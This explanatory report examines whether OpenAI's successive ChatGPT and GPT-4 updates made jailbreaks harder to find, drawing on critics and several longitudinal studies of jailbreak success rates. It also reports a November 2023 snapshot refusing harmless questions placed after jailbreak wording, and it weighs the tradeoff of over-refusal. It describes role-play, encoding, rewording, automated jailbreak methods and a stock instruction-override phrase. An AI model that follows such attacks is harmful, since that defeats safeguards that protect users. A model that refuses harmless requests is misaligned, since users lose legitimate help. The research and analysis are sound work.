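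The more serious gap in the argument about iterative deployment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in much more than their safety training. GPT-4 was a more capable model, and OpenAI had removed some erotic text from its initial training data, which required no feedback from ChatGPT's users. Comparing the early GPT-4 with the launch version would be cleaner. OpenAI printed replies from both, and the launch version's were much safer, but it warned that it had "cherry picked" the examples. It published no equivalent of the 82% figure for that pair or for the updates of December, January and February, so the claim that each of those updates helped rests on reasoning about the method.

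### The evidence on jailbreaks themselves

Albert, who had written jailbreaks for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, provided some of the best support for OpenAI from the period, and he had no obvious reason to flatter the company. He told Freethink that simple role-play jailbreaks had worked "really well" on GPT-3.5 but worked less well on GPT-4, so jailbreaks had to be more complex. Leike had predicted this. Albert's account is one person's impression. Independent researchers later measured success rates for both models.

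In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI claimed only that its training had made bad behaviour harder to elicit. It wrote that "doing so is still possible" and that jailbreaks still existed. While that remained true, OpenAI considered it important to monitor for abuse and to be able to improve the model quickly. In its launch post for GPT-4, it told developers that the system message was the easiest way to jailbreak the model.

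In the post, OpenAI also wrote that it expected the "risk per token", roughly the harm that each piece of a model's output could do, to increase as AI systems improved, so its safeguards would have to become extremely reliable. Taken at face value, an 82% cut in harmful answers leaves 18% of them, so the total risk would be higher than before if each harmful answer could do more than about 5.6 times as much harm (1 / 0.18).

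## The case that each fix was followed by a new jailbreak

OpenAI's critics mostly agreed with the company about how it fixed jailbreaks, but disagreed about the results. They thought training on examples left the underlying weakness in place, so users would keep finding new jailbreaks however many OpenAI fixed.

### A company that could not control its chatbot

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made an early version of this argument in December 2022. OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into saying something racist, he wrote, and had capable people working on it with the best techniques they knew. Users tricked it anyway, so Alexander concluded that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". He thought this was bad even if nobody cared about rude chatbots, because the people he had talked to in the field admitted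 that they had no better technique ready for more powerful systems.

Alexander also thought the kind of failure mattered. ChatGPT would refuse a plain request but answer the same request when it was written in a strange typing style or a computer encoding. No person who had decided to keep a secret would give it away for that reason. He doubted that OpenAI could solve the problem with more training, because punishing unhelpful answers would encourage false ones, and punishing false answers would encourage offensive ones.

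His evidence that this kind of training has limits came from an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter trained to block any continuation of a story in which a character got hurt. In the first round, contractors wrote examples of injuries that the filter missed. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples in the second round, and contractors wrote more in the third. The researchers retrained the filter after each round. People wrote about 6,400 of the added examples, and GPT-3 supplied another 12,500.

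The average time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes, and from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested word changes. The failures that remained were less blatant, but contractors could still find them.

Alexander guessed that another 6,000 examples might halve the failure rate again without ever bringing it to zero. If that pattern held, it would be quite encouraging for OpenAI, because after five halvings, or about 30,000 examples, a contractor who had needed 13 minutes to find each failure would need about seven hours. But Ziegler and colleagues measured only one doubling of that time, so there is no evidence that the next batch would have worked as well.

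The experiment also differs from ChatGPT's training more than Alexander's essay suggests. He described it as RLHF, but Redwood had trained a separate filter and left the story-writing model unchanged. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the stories, since the writing model could generate another continuation, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would annoy its users.

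Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its "immediate PR problem" and thought that within months or years ChatGPT might reach the usual level of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives can break it" and everyone else uses it as intended. Leike predicted something close to this three months later. They disagreed about whether the method would be good enough for a system in which even one failure would be disastrous, and Alexander thought it would not.

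Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar reject the alarm over jailbreaks in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They argue that training a model to behave well protects ordinary users from harm they did not ask for, but was never going to stop people who set out to misuse the model. On this view, a jailbroken ChatGPT is doing what its user wants against its maker's wishes, which is little evidence of whether AI systems will act on aims of their own.

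This is a good answer to the claim that jailbreaks show a model out of control, but a weaker answer to Alexander's narrower point that a company tried hard to instil one specific behaviour and failed. OpenAI later conceded something similar about future systems. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 passage in which Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that techniques such as RLHF "will not scale to superintelligence". Their reason was that people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, which is a different problem from jailbreaks.

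### Fixes made case by case

Other observers focused on how OpenAI handled reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team, was organising an event at which thousands of hackers would attack chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. She told O'Brien (2023), in *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*, that the existing process was "kind of a scattershot approach". She said people found a flaw, it went viral on Twitter, and the company might then fix it if it was bad enough or if the person pointing it out was influential.

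Vaibhav Kumar's experience fits this, since OpenAI answered him only after his methods had spread. But Chowdhury was criticising how companies chose which flaws to fix. She did not think fixing them was hopeless, and she described her event as a direct way to give companies feedback. If she was right, better reporting would have produced better updates.

Alex Albert, who ran the jailbreak website, described one such case in The Cognitive Revolution's April 2023 podcast interview, *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. He recalled that the original jailbreak was a plain instruction to play an immoral character. After OpenAI fixed it, he found that "a slight variation off that theme" still worked, even on GPT-4. This kind of case supports the critics most strongly, because the new jailbreak differed so little from the one OpenAI had fixed.

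In the same interview, however, Albert gave OpenAI some credit, saying that the company had seemed to update the older model every two weeks and that although each update missed some things, "it did, over time, kind of refine it". Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that he expected "sort of a race" in which some jailbreaks would stop working and people would find others.

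### Why the attacker has the easier job

A defender has to make the model refuse a forbidden request in every possible wording, while an attacker needs only one wording that works. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to computer security, where a defender cannot stay ahead if new attacks take much less work than new defences. Jailbreaks are easy enough to produce that bloggers maintain working lists of them, whereas a defence usually means retraining the model and tends not to carry over to other attacks.

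Williams-King and colleagues also point out that a language model reads its developer's instructions and its user's text as one stream. Anything a user types can therefore act as an instruction, which gives attackers a lot of freedom. The closest parallel they draw is to programs written in languages such as C, where careless code can let outside data overwrite the program's own workings. Programmers patched such bugs for decades without eliminating them. The lasting remedies were to prove mathematically that a program was safe or to write it in a language that prevents the bug. They predict that attackers will keep winning against chatbots until developers find a comparable change in design.

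One of their examples is a stock phrase telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, which they write worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phrase overrode developers' prompt instructions, which are a different safeguard from trained refusals, and the period starts before ChatGPT existed. The example does show how long a simple and widely known weakness could last.

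Critics can point to a longer record in image recognition, where researchers also use adversarial training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that after a decade and more than 9,000 papers, it is still easy to fool an image classifier if the attacker can see its inner workings. ChatGPT's users could not see inside the model, so their task was harder. But text gives attackers more room than small changes to an image do, and researchers have found jailbreaks on open models that also worked on closed ones.

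A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of attackers matters so much. Suppose a newly written prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the model's refusals, and each attempt is independent. Ten professional testers who write 20 prompts each have a chance of finding at least one jailbreak of

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

A thousand hobbyists writing 20 prompts each would expect to find 20 jailbreaks. If OpenAI then made the model ten times harder to jailbreak, the testers' chance of finding one would fall to about 2%, and they might reasonably conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The hobbyists would still find two on average, and would have an 86% chance of finding at least one, which anyone could copy once it was posted.

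In the same example, new jailbreaks became ten times rarer, which is the progress OpenAI hoped for, yet a new jailbreak was still very likely to follow the fix. So the critics' observation is compatible with convergence. To refute convergence, they would have to show that new jailbreaks were about as easy to find after the fixes as before.

Making an attack harder can also be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can always succeed. Someone who wants a rude joke may give up after ten minutes, and so may someone who is idly curious about a crime. Locks and spam filters work on the same principle. But this helps only if most attackers have to make the extra effort, and when one person can post a jailbreak for thousands to copy, only the first does. An update then helps mainly if it stops known jailbreaks soon after they spread.

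### The two weaknesses Wei and colleagues proposed

The asymmetry alone does not explain why so many wordings are left to find. If the model had learned the rule behind its refusals, an unfamiliar wording would make no difference. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training does not teach the model this rule, and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

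They call the first weakness competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. In the earlier example of a chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel, the user adds a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that is hard to obey while refusing. Training has penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it obeys. Once it has begun an answer, its training in predicting text favours carrying on, because people seldom break off a helpful reply to refuse.

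To test this, the researchers kept the structure of an attack and changed the instruction that was supposed to make it succeed. One attack succeeded against GPT-4 on about 7 of 32 harmful requests, but on only about 2 after they replaced the wording it told the model to use with a neutral greeting. Another succeeded on 8, and on none after they reversed its rules. Chance might explain the first difference but is very unlikely to explain the second.

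The second weakness, mismatched generalization, is that safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do. Pre-training on a huge range of text teaches the model many abilities, including reading other languages and simple codes, but safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of prompts. If a user puts the request for the novel's ending into a code, the model may be able to read and answer it without ever having learned to refuse requests in that form. This would account for the failures that Alexander found so inhuman.

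The best evidence that fixing known jailbreaks leaves others open came from Claude. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role-play, and it refused nearly all the role-play attacks, including some that worked on GPT-4. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. Claude had learned something broader than the individual examples, since it refused a whole family of prompts, but it had not learned the rule that Anthropic presumably wanted. It also refused a harmless question when the researchers put one inside the same role-play prompts.

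### Why they expected scale not to help

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger and training them on more data would not be enough to remove either weakness, though AI companies had improved their models largely that way.

Competing objectives come from what training rewards, regardless of the model's size. Wei and colleagues suggested that fully removing this weakness might take a different kind of training, such as one that builds in human values from pre-training onwards. The InstructGPT method penalizes the model for moving away from its imitation-trained version, so training can make the odds of a refusal very large but never infinite, and some chance of the forbidden answer always remains. Jailbreaking means finding a prompt for which that chance is high.

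The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* takes this further, citing a mathematical result by Yotam Wolf and colleagues. According to the post, they proved that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, there are prompts that greatly raise that chance, so developers can make jailbreaks harder but not impossible. Even if that summary is right, a proof that such a prompt exists doesn't establish how long it would take to find, which is what matters to OpenAI's claim.

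Scale can make mismatched generalization worse, because each new ability adds another possible form for a request. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests in one common encoding, so that attack failed on it. GPT-4 understood them and sometimes answered. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter cannot flag text it cannot decode. OpenAI already used GPT-4 itself to grade refusals while training GPT-4, but the attacks still worked on the resulting model, so a capable grader was evidently not enough without training prompts that covered the unusual forms.

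However, simple role-play attacks worked much less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 had more safety training as well as greater scale, so size may not explain the whole difference. Later work suggests that attacks on larger models do need more computing, but that the increase varies greatly between attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 50% risk of harmful output. An automated search for text to add to a request needed 24.3 trillion operations on the smallest open Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 482 trillion on the largest, which has 7 billion. That is 19.8 times as many. Another attack, called JailBroken like Wei and colleagues' paper, needed only 2.7 times as many operations on the larger model.

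Safety training was similarly uneven. On another small model, it raised the computation needed for two attacks by about 57% and 21%, but the automated search succeeded against the safety-trained model after failing within its set limit against the original. These models are tiny compared with ChatGPT, and a gaming graphics card can perform 482 trillion operations in less than a minute. Still, the pattern supports the critics' suspicion that a gain against one attack may help little against the next.

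Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not reveal how they had trained their models. The weaknesses may also be partly fixable. Safety training often affects little beyond the first few words of a reply, and researchers at Princeton found that extending it further into the reply stopped some attacks but made the model somewhat less useful (Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*).

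### OpenAI's bug bounty left jailbreaks out

OpenAI itself said that jailbreaks have no simple fix. By early April 2023, Greg Brockman had written, in response to one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks, that OpenAI was "considering starting a bounty program" or a network of red-teamers. On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced a programme that paid between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. In the rules, OpenAI explained that problems with a model's safety are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", a line that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted the same day. A later version of the rules gives DAN as an example of what not to send.

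Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that the exclusion made him wonder whether the programme was "just lip service". Critics can also cite it as evidence against the idea that jailbreaks can be patched one at a time. An engineer can fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty code and checking that the attack no longer works, but a jailbreak has no faulty lines of code. OpenAI can add the prompt to the training data and hope that the next model generalises from it, and by its own account this "often involves substantial research and a broader approach".

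But OpenAI had argued that many examples together would make the model more robust, not that it could patch jailbreaks one at a time. The rules asked people to report jailbreaks through a separate form so that researchers could use them to improve the model. OpenAI probably also had a practical reason to exclude jailbreaks from the rewards. If people could write a new variation in an afternoon, paying even the minimum reward for each one would have been expensive. That explanation hardly helps OpenAI, though, since it would hold only if new jailbreaks were still easy to write four weeks after GPT-4 came out.

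The exclusion may also reflect how little harm most jailbreaks did. When OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty, for safety problems, it ruled out jailbreaks that only produced rude language or information "easily findable via search engines". Much of what people got out of ChatGPT in its first months fits that description, including Metz's example, an explanation of how to pick a lock. Jailbreaks that only give users what they could find elsewhere in a minute embarrass OpenAI somewhat but do the public very little harm, however many new ones appear.

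Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), draw the wider conclusion that trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In *AI safety is not a model property* they still consider it worthwhile to train models to refuse, particularly for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The argument that people could find the same thing elsewhere does not justify producing such material. That argument is also weaker for more capable models, which may be able to help with things that a search engine cannot.

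## Whether later versions resisted old and new jailbreaks

Once OpenAI offered developers dated snapshots of ChatGPT's model, outside researchers could test the same jailbreaks on different versions and count how often each one answered. Several groups did, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different kinds of resistance.

### Old jailbreaks, new jailbreaks and effort

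Researchers can test a version on jailbreaks that were already public when OpenAI released it, or on ones new to the model, including reworded old ones. As with OpenAI's own tests, only the second kind of test gives much indication of how the version will handle future jailbreaks. Researchers can also measure how many attempts or hours it takes to find a prompt that works.

Convergence concerns how rare or hard to find new jailbreaks become, so the success rate of old ones can fall to zero without it. A simple model with invented numbers shows why:

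working jailbreaks at any time = new ones found per week × weeks until OpenAI blocks each one

Suppose users find ten new working jailbreaks a week and each lasts four weeks. Forty then work at any given time.

| Scenario | Found per week | Weeks until blocked | Working at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| OpenAI blocks them twice as fast | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Users find half as many | 5 | 4 | 20 |
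| Each four-weekly update cuts discovery by 10%, after one year | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| The same, after two years | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |

The number of working jailbreak prompts can fall to twenty because OpenAI blocks them faster or because users find new ones more slowly, so a count from a single week would not show which happened. Convergence requires the discovery rate to fall, because if users keep finding ten prompts a week, OpenAI has to block ten more every week to keep the number at twenty.

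How quickly people find new jailbreaks also depends on how many are trying. ChatGPT's audience grew very quickly in its first months, so new jailbreaks could have kept appearing steadily in early 2023 even if each one had become harder to find. The success rate of new attempts would be a better measure of resistance, but nobody seems to have tracked it across versions of ChatGPT.

### Known jailbreaks on GPT-3.5

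Shen and colleagues, who had tested the Moderation endpoint, also tried jailbreaks from their collection on three snapshots of GPT-3.5. They chose 55 prompts by taking the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two random ones from each of their eleven major groups of related jailbreaks. They combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asked each combination five times, which gave 107,250 replies per snapshot. A reply that only described the subject did not count as a success. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups.

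| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak | Major groups, average | Major groups, best prompts | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The best prompts score 0.998 in this comparison and 0.994 in the endpoint test. The scores apparently differ because the researchers chose the best prompt separately for each subject area here.

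GPT-3.5's results barely changed between March and June, with the average falling by only 0.014. Six of the eleven major jailbreak groups were in circulation before 1 March, so by 13 June they had been public for at least fifteen weeks. Four of the other five had also appeared by then. If OpenAI had been training GPT-3.5 effectively on known jailbreaks, the June snapshot should have done clearly better. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers collected prompts until December 2023, so some of the 55 were newer than the June snapshot. But those prompts belonged to groups of similar wording, and most of the groups were old.

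In the November snapshot, the prompts' average success rate fell by 85%, and 39 of the 55 worked less than a tenth of the time. Taken alone, this looks like the steady improvement in resistance to jailbreaks that OpenAI had hoped for.

However, the November snapshot answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak as often as its predecessors did, about 41% of the time. A user was therefore four times as likely to get an answer by asking directly as by using a typical jailbreak. The researchers also put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, after jailbreaks that no longer worked, and the model refused to answer those too. It seems to have refused because of the jailbreak's wording, whatever question followed.

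Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, but they could not tell whether it was part of the model or a separate check on the text users sent. The suspected safeguard worked less well on obscure prompts. Jailbreaks from smaller groups kept a quarter of their March success rate, compared with 15% for the major groups, and three of the 129 still worked more than 80% of the time. One would expect this if OpenAI mostly collected jailbreaks that had spread widely.

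### One known jailbreak on GPT-4

GPT-4 improved sooner, at least against one jailbreak. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. They asked each question with and without a role-play jailbreak, which was the prompt with the most votes on Alex Albert's website. They labelled the replies to the questions without the jailbreak by hand.

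| Model | Version | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

With 100 questions, chance could easily explain the four-point fall on GPT-3.5, but not the 47-point fall on GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 result agrees with the larger test, in which the March and June snapshots were nearly equal.

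The jailbreak seems to belong to a group that first appeared on 11 March 2023, so OpenAI had about three months to train both June versions on it. The company evidently fixed much of the problem in GPT-4, its paid model, but almost none of it in GPT-3.5, even though the jailbreak was public and popular. OpenAI may have put more work into GPT-4, or GPT-4 may have learned more from the same examples.

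Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June. But they also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. When they told it not to apologise or mention being an AI, it complied on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. A jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that ignores more instructions will probably ignore more jailbreaks. Some of the fall from 78% to 31% may therefore not have come from GPT-4 getting better at recognising harm.

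The 31% also depends on the questions. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same jailbreak on GPT-4, apparently also the June version, and the jailbreak succeeded 62% of the time. The paper used 160 questions on subjects such as political campaigning, and GPT-4 answered 38% of them without a jailbreak.

Measured success rates also depend on how researchers judge the replies. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 assign three separate labels to each reply, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 94.8% of 640 replies. Searching the same replies for standard refusal phrases matched the annotators only 75.6% of the time. A success rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to what another would find, and it is safer to compare versions within a study.

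### Reworded and newly written jailbreaks

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 had learned to refuse familiar jailbreak prompts, so Shen and colleagues automatically reworded them in six ways. Changing 1% of the words raised the best prompts' success rate from 0.477 to 0.517, changing 5% raised it to 0.778, and changing 10% raised it to 0.857.

Averaged across all 55 prompts, rewording helped less. The success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388, depending on the variant, which is at most 57% of the original prompts' rate in March. It was also slightly below the rate for plain questions. So the November snapshot may have gained some resistance to more than the exact wordings. But careless rewording can also spoil a jailbreak, and the researchers report trying the reworded prompts only on the November snapshot, so there is no figure for how well they would have worked in March.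 The average was lower after changing 10% of the words than after changing 5%, which suggests that rewording did spoil some jailbreaks.

The success of the best prompts also matters more to an attacker than the average over all 55, because an attacker can try several and keep the one that works best. The best prompts regained most of their former success.

Some researchers have written programs that search for a new jailbreak for each question, usually by having one language model attack another, as Preamble did. Training a model on earlier jailbreak prompts is less useful against these attacks.

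Chu and colleagues tested human-written and automated jailbreaks every two weeks in early 2024 on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that developers got by default. After OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 snapshot to a January 2024 one on 16 February 2024, three popular human-written jailbreaks became much less effective, while the effectiveness of three automated ones changed little. GPT-4's default version did not change, and the attacks on it worked about as well throughout, apart from minor declines for two.

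These dates also suggest that a known jailbreak could last for months. The role-play jailbreak that Chen and colleagues used worked 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 in the main test by Chu and colleagues, and it stopped working only with the switch. If its group first appeared on 11 March 2023, it worked on the default GPT-3.5 for about eleven months, compared with the four weeks assumed in the model above. In November, OpenAI had released a snapshot that blocked most such prompts, but developers who did not choose it kept the weaker one for another three months. People using the ChatGPT website may have received the fix earlier.

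*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), later extended to newer models, is the closest thing to a test of convergence. The researchers ran the same three automated programs on ten dated versions of OpenAI's models, released between June 2023 and November 2024. If the same program succeeds less often against a later version, new jailbreaks have probably become harder to find.

Resistance did not rise steadily:

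- Among the GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 resisted best overall. The January 2024 version was weaker again.
- Among the GPT-4 versions, the one from January 2024 did best against all three programs. The April 2024 version did worst against one program, and the June 2023 version did worst against the other two.
- GPT-4o, a later model, improved, and its November 2024 version resisted better than those of May and August.

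The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was also the worst of its family at classifying text, and Liu, Cong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new safety systems were responsible. They cite OpenAI's mention of such systems when it announced GPTs, its customisable chatbots. This evidence is indirect, since the version they tested was a snapshot for developers. If they are right, OpenAI may have loosened the safeguards in January because they hurt performance on other tasks too much.

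GPT-4o's improvement is the best sign of convergence in these tests. But researchers had published all three automated attack programs by the end of 2023, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o on prompts that the programs generated. To show convergence, a version would have to do better against attacks that its developers had never seen.

### Whether GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5

OpenAI's main evidence for its method was that GPT-4 refused more than GPT-3.5. Independent tests of the two models with jailbreaks came out differently.

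*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested 78 jailbreaks collected from Albert's website up to 27 April 2023. The researchers wrote 40 questions covering eight uses that OpenAI prohibited, asked each question five times with every jailbreak, and judged the replies by hand.

| Subject of the question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, such as harassment | 73% | 45% |
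| Illegal activities | 86% | 70% |
| Violating privacy | 86% | 70% |
| Adult content | 84% | 69% |
| Unauthorised legal, medical or financial advice | 79% | 66% |
| Fraud and deception | 88% | 76% |
| Political campaigning | 100% | 100% |
| High-risk government decisions | 100% | 100% |
| All subjects | 87.2% | 74.6% |

The paper's text gives 87.2% as the jailbreak success rate for GPT-4, but by its own counts that is the rate for GPT-3.5. Neither model seemed to restrict questions about campaigning or government decisions. Excluding these two subjects, jailbreaks worked 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 66% on GPT-4. GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak in this test, but most attempts still worked. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered none of 25 requests for help with fraud.

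Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found the same average success rate, 0.685, for the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They do not explain the tie, but GPT-4's lower rates on some subjects offset its higher rates on others. GPT-4 answered less often on physical harm (0.469, against 0.603 for GPT-3.5), hate speech (0.512 against 0.587) and malware (0.568 against 0.640). It answered more often on financial advice (0.829 against 0.746), economic harm (0.825 against 0.750), health (0.687 against 0.616) and legal opinions (0.836 against 0.779). Across all thirteen subjects, the differences in each direction add up to 0.339.

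GPT-4 did worse mostly on subjects where an answer is often harmless, and GPT-3.5 answered most of those questions without a jailbreak. In the six areas where GPT-3.5 refused nearly every plain question, its average success rate with jailbreaks was 0.60 and GPT-4's was 0.55. GPT-4 was somewhat more resistant in those areas, but the gain was much smaller than the 17 points in the test by Liu, Deng and colleagues.

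The different dates may explain part of the remaining gap. The 78 jailbreaks from Albert's site were all public within six weeks of GPT-4's release, so most of their writers had probably tested them on GPT-3.5. The larger collection ran until December 2023, which gave writers time to adapt to GPT-4. But about 90% of the jailbreaks on one site in that collection were for GPT-3.5, and fewer than 3% were for GPT-4, so adaptation probably doesn't explain all of it. The two teams also used different questions.

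GPT-3.5 had weaker defences than GPT-4, but the best jailbreaks worked equally well on both. Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on each model.

These tests also cast some doubt on OpenAI's figure of an 82% fall in answers to disallowed requests from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Chen and colleagues found that the March version of GPT-4 answered 21% of their plain questions, while ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model answered 2%. In the six most clearly harmful areas of the larger test, GPT-4 answered about 13% of plain questions and GPT-3.5 about 9%. OpenAI may have compared GPT-4 with an older GPT-3.5 model or used harder prompts.

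### How much effort a jailbreak took

Albert's impression was that jailbreaks had to be more complex for GPT-4. Shen and colleagues found a similar trend in length. Jailbreaks in their collection averaged 555 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), 1.5 times the length of an ordinary prompt. They were longest in June, September and November 2023, months in which OpenAI released new models or features.

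Longer prompts don't necessarily mean that users had to work harder after each update. Length correlated only weakly with success (0.156, which chance could explain), and writers may have added to prompts that already worked. Length also reflects only the work of writing a jailbreak, which others could copy in a few seconds.

In the rewording test on the November 2023 snapshot, a typical jailbreak needed seven to ten automatic rewordings to beat its previous success rate, and the best prompts needed two to four. A program can produce that many versions very quickly, so OpenAI's fix delayed attackers only slightly.

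The automated searches took longer. Chu and colleagues report that the three programs from the longitudinal test needed 338 to 772 minutes to work through 160 questions, or roughly two to five minutes per question. Those times are averages over eight models from several companies and depend partly on internet delays. On GPT-4 in 2024, the programs succeeded on 41%, 71% and 80% of the questions, so for many questions a few minutes of computing was enough to find a new jailbreak.

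These are single measurements, each taken at the time of its study. They show that jailbreaks took little effort, but not whether they were becoming harder, because we don't have the same measurements for earlier and later versions.

### The DAN series and the versions before March 2023

The DAN prompts are the best link between these tests and ChatGPT's first months, because users wrote most of the series then. Liu, Deng and colleagues tried four of them, running each prompt five times on each of their 40 questions, so the highest possible score for a prompt was 200.

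| Prompt | Date listed | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 |

The researchers concluded that OpenAI had gradually become aware of the older patterns and blocked them, and that users had responded with better prompts. This matches the critics' account and fits the results. DAN 5.0 still worked nearly half the time, so any fix was only partial, and the success rate had almost completely recovered by the next version tested.

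The numbers would also fit if DAN 5.0 was a weaker prompt from the start and later writers improved it. Telling the two explanations apart would have required testing DAN 5.0 on the version of ChatGPT that was running when the prompt came out.

The dates don't settle the matter either. Know Your Meme dates DAN 5.0 to 4 February, so 25 February is probably when someone added it to Albert's website, and the dates for DAN 7.0 and 8.6 may also be when they were added. The researchers do not name the model they used for this comparison. If it was the 1 March snapshot, DAN 5.0 had been public for 25 days when OpenAI froze the model, and DAN 9.0 did not exist yet. OpenAI could then have trained the model on DAN 5.0 but not on DAN 9.0, which would support the idea that it had partly fixed DAN 5.0.

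None of these studies tested ChatGPT as it was in December, January or February. The earliest version with a measured jailbreak success rate is the snapshot of 1 March 2023. OpenAI offered no dated copies of earlier versions. The one careful comparison of two January versions, by Frieder and colleagues, used mathematics questions rather than jailbreaks.

The average success rate of 0.685 on 1 March could have gradually fallen from a higher rate in December, such as 90%, or it could be the same as when ChatGPT launched. The March snapshot may also differ from the version the website was running that day. Agarwal said that OpenAI added the jailbreaks it found to its testing data, so the company may have success rates for the winter versions, but it has not published them.

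## What the updates cost in helpfulness

Jailbreak tests count refusals as correct responses, so a chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly and be useless. A drop in successful jailbreaks is therefore an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests. Nobody measured whether it did for ChatGPT's first three months, but researchers later tested the March 2023 snapshot and its successors on both harmless and harmful requests.

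### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose a chatbot gives every request a suspicion score and refuses anything above a threshold. ChatGPT has no explicit score of this kind, but the model is close enough to show how refusing harmless requests is linked to answering harmful ones. Suppose also that harmless requests score 40 on average and harmful ones 60, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The groups then overlap, so some harmless requests look more suspicious than some harmful ones.

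| Refuse above | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered by a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 55 | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 prevents more than half of the wrongful refusals, but it nearly doubles the share of harmful requests that get an answer. The last column shows a model that is better at telling the groups apart, with harmful requests averaging 70 and harmless ones still averaging 40. With the threshold at 55, this model makes each mistake 7% of the time, compared with 16% for the original at 50. A developer can therefore reduce both errors at once only by improving the model's judgement, not by moving the threshold.

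The right threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the original model with a threshold of 50 wrongly refuses about 156 requests and answers about 3 harmful ones. That is a terrible tradeoff if the harmful requests are for rude jokes, but it may be a good one if they are for help with a weapon.

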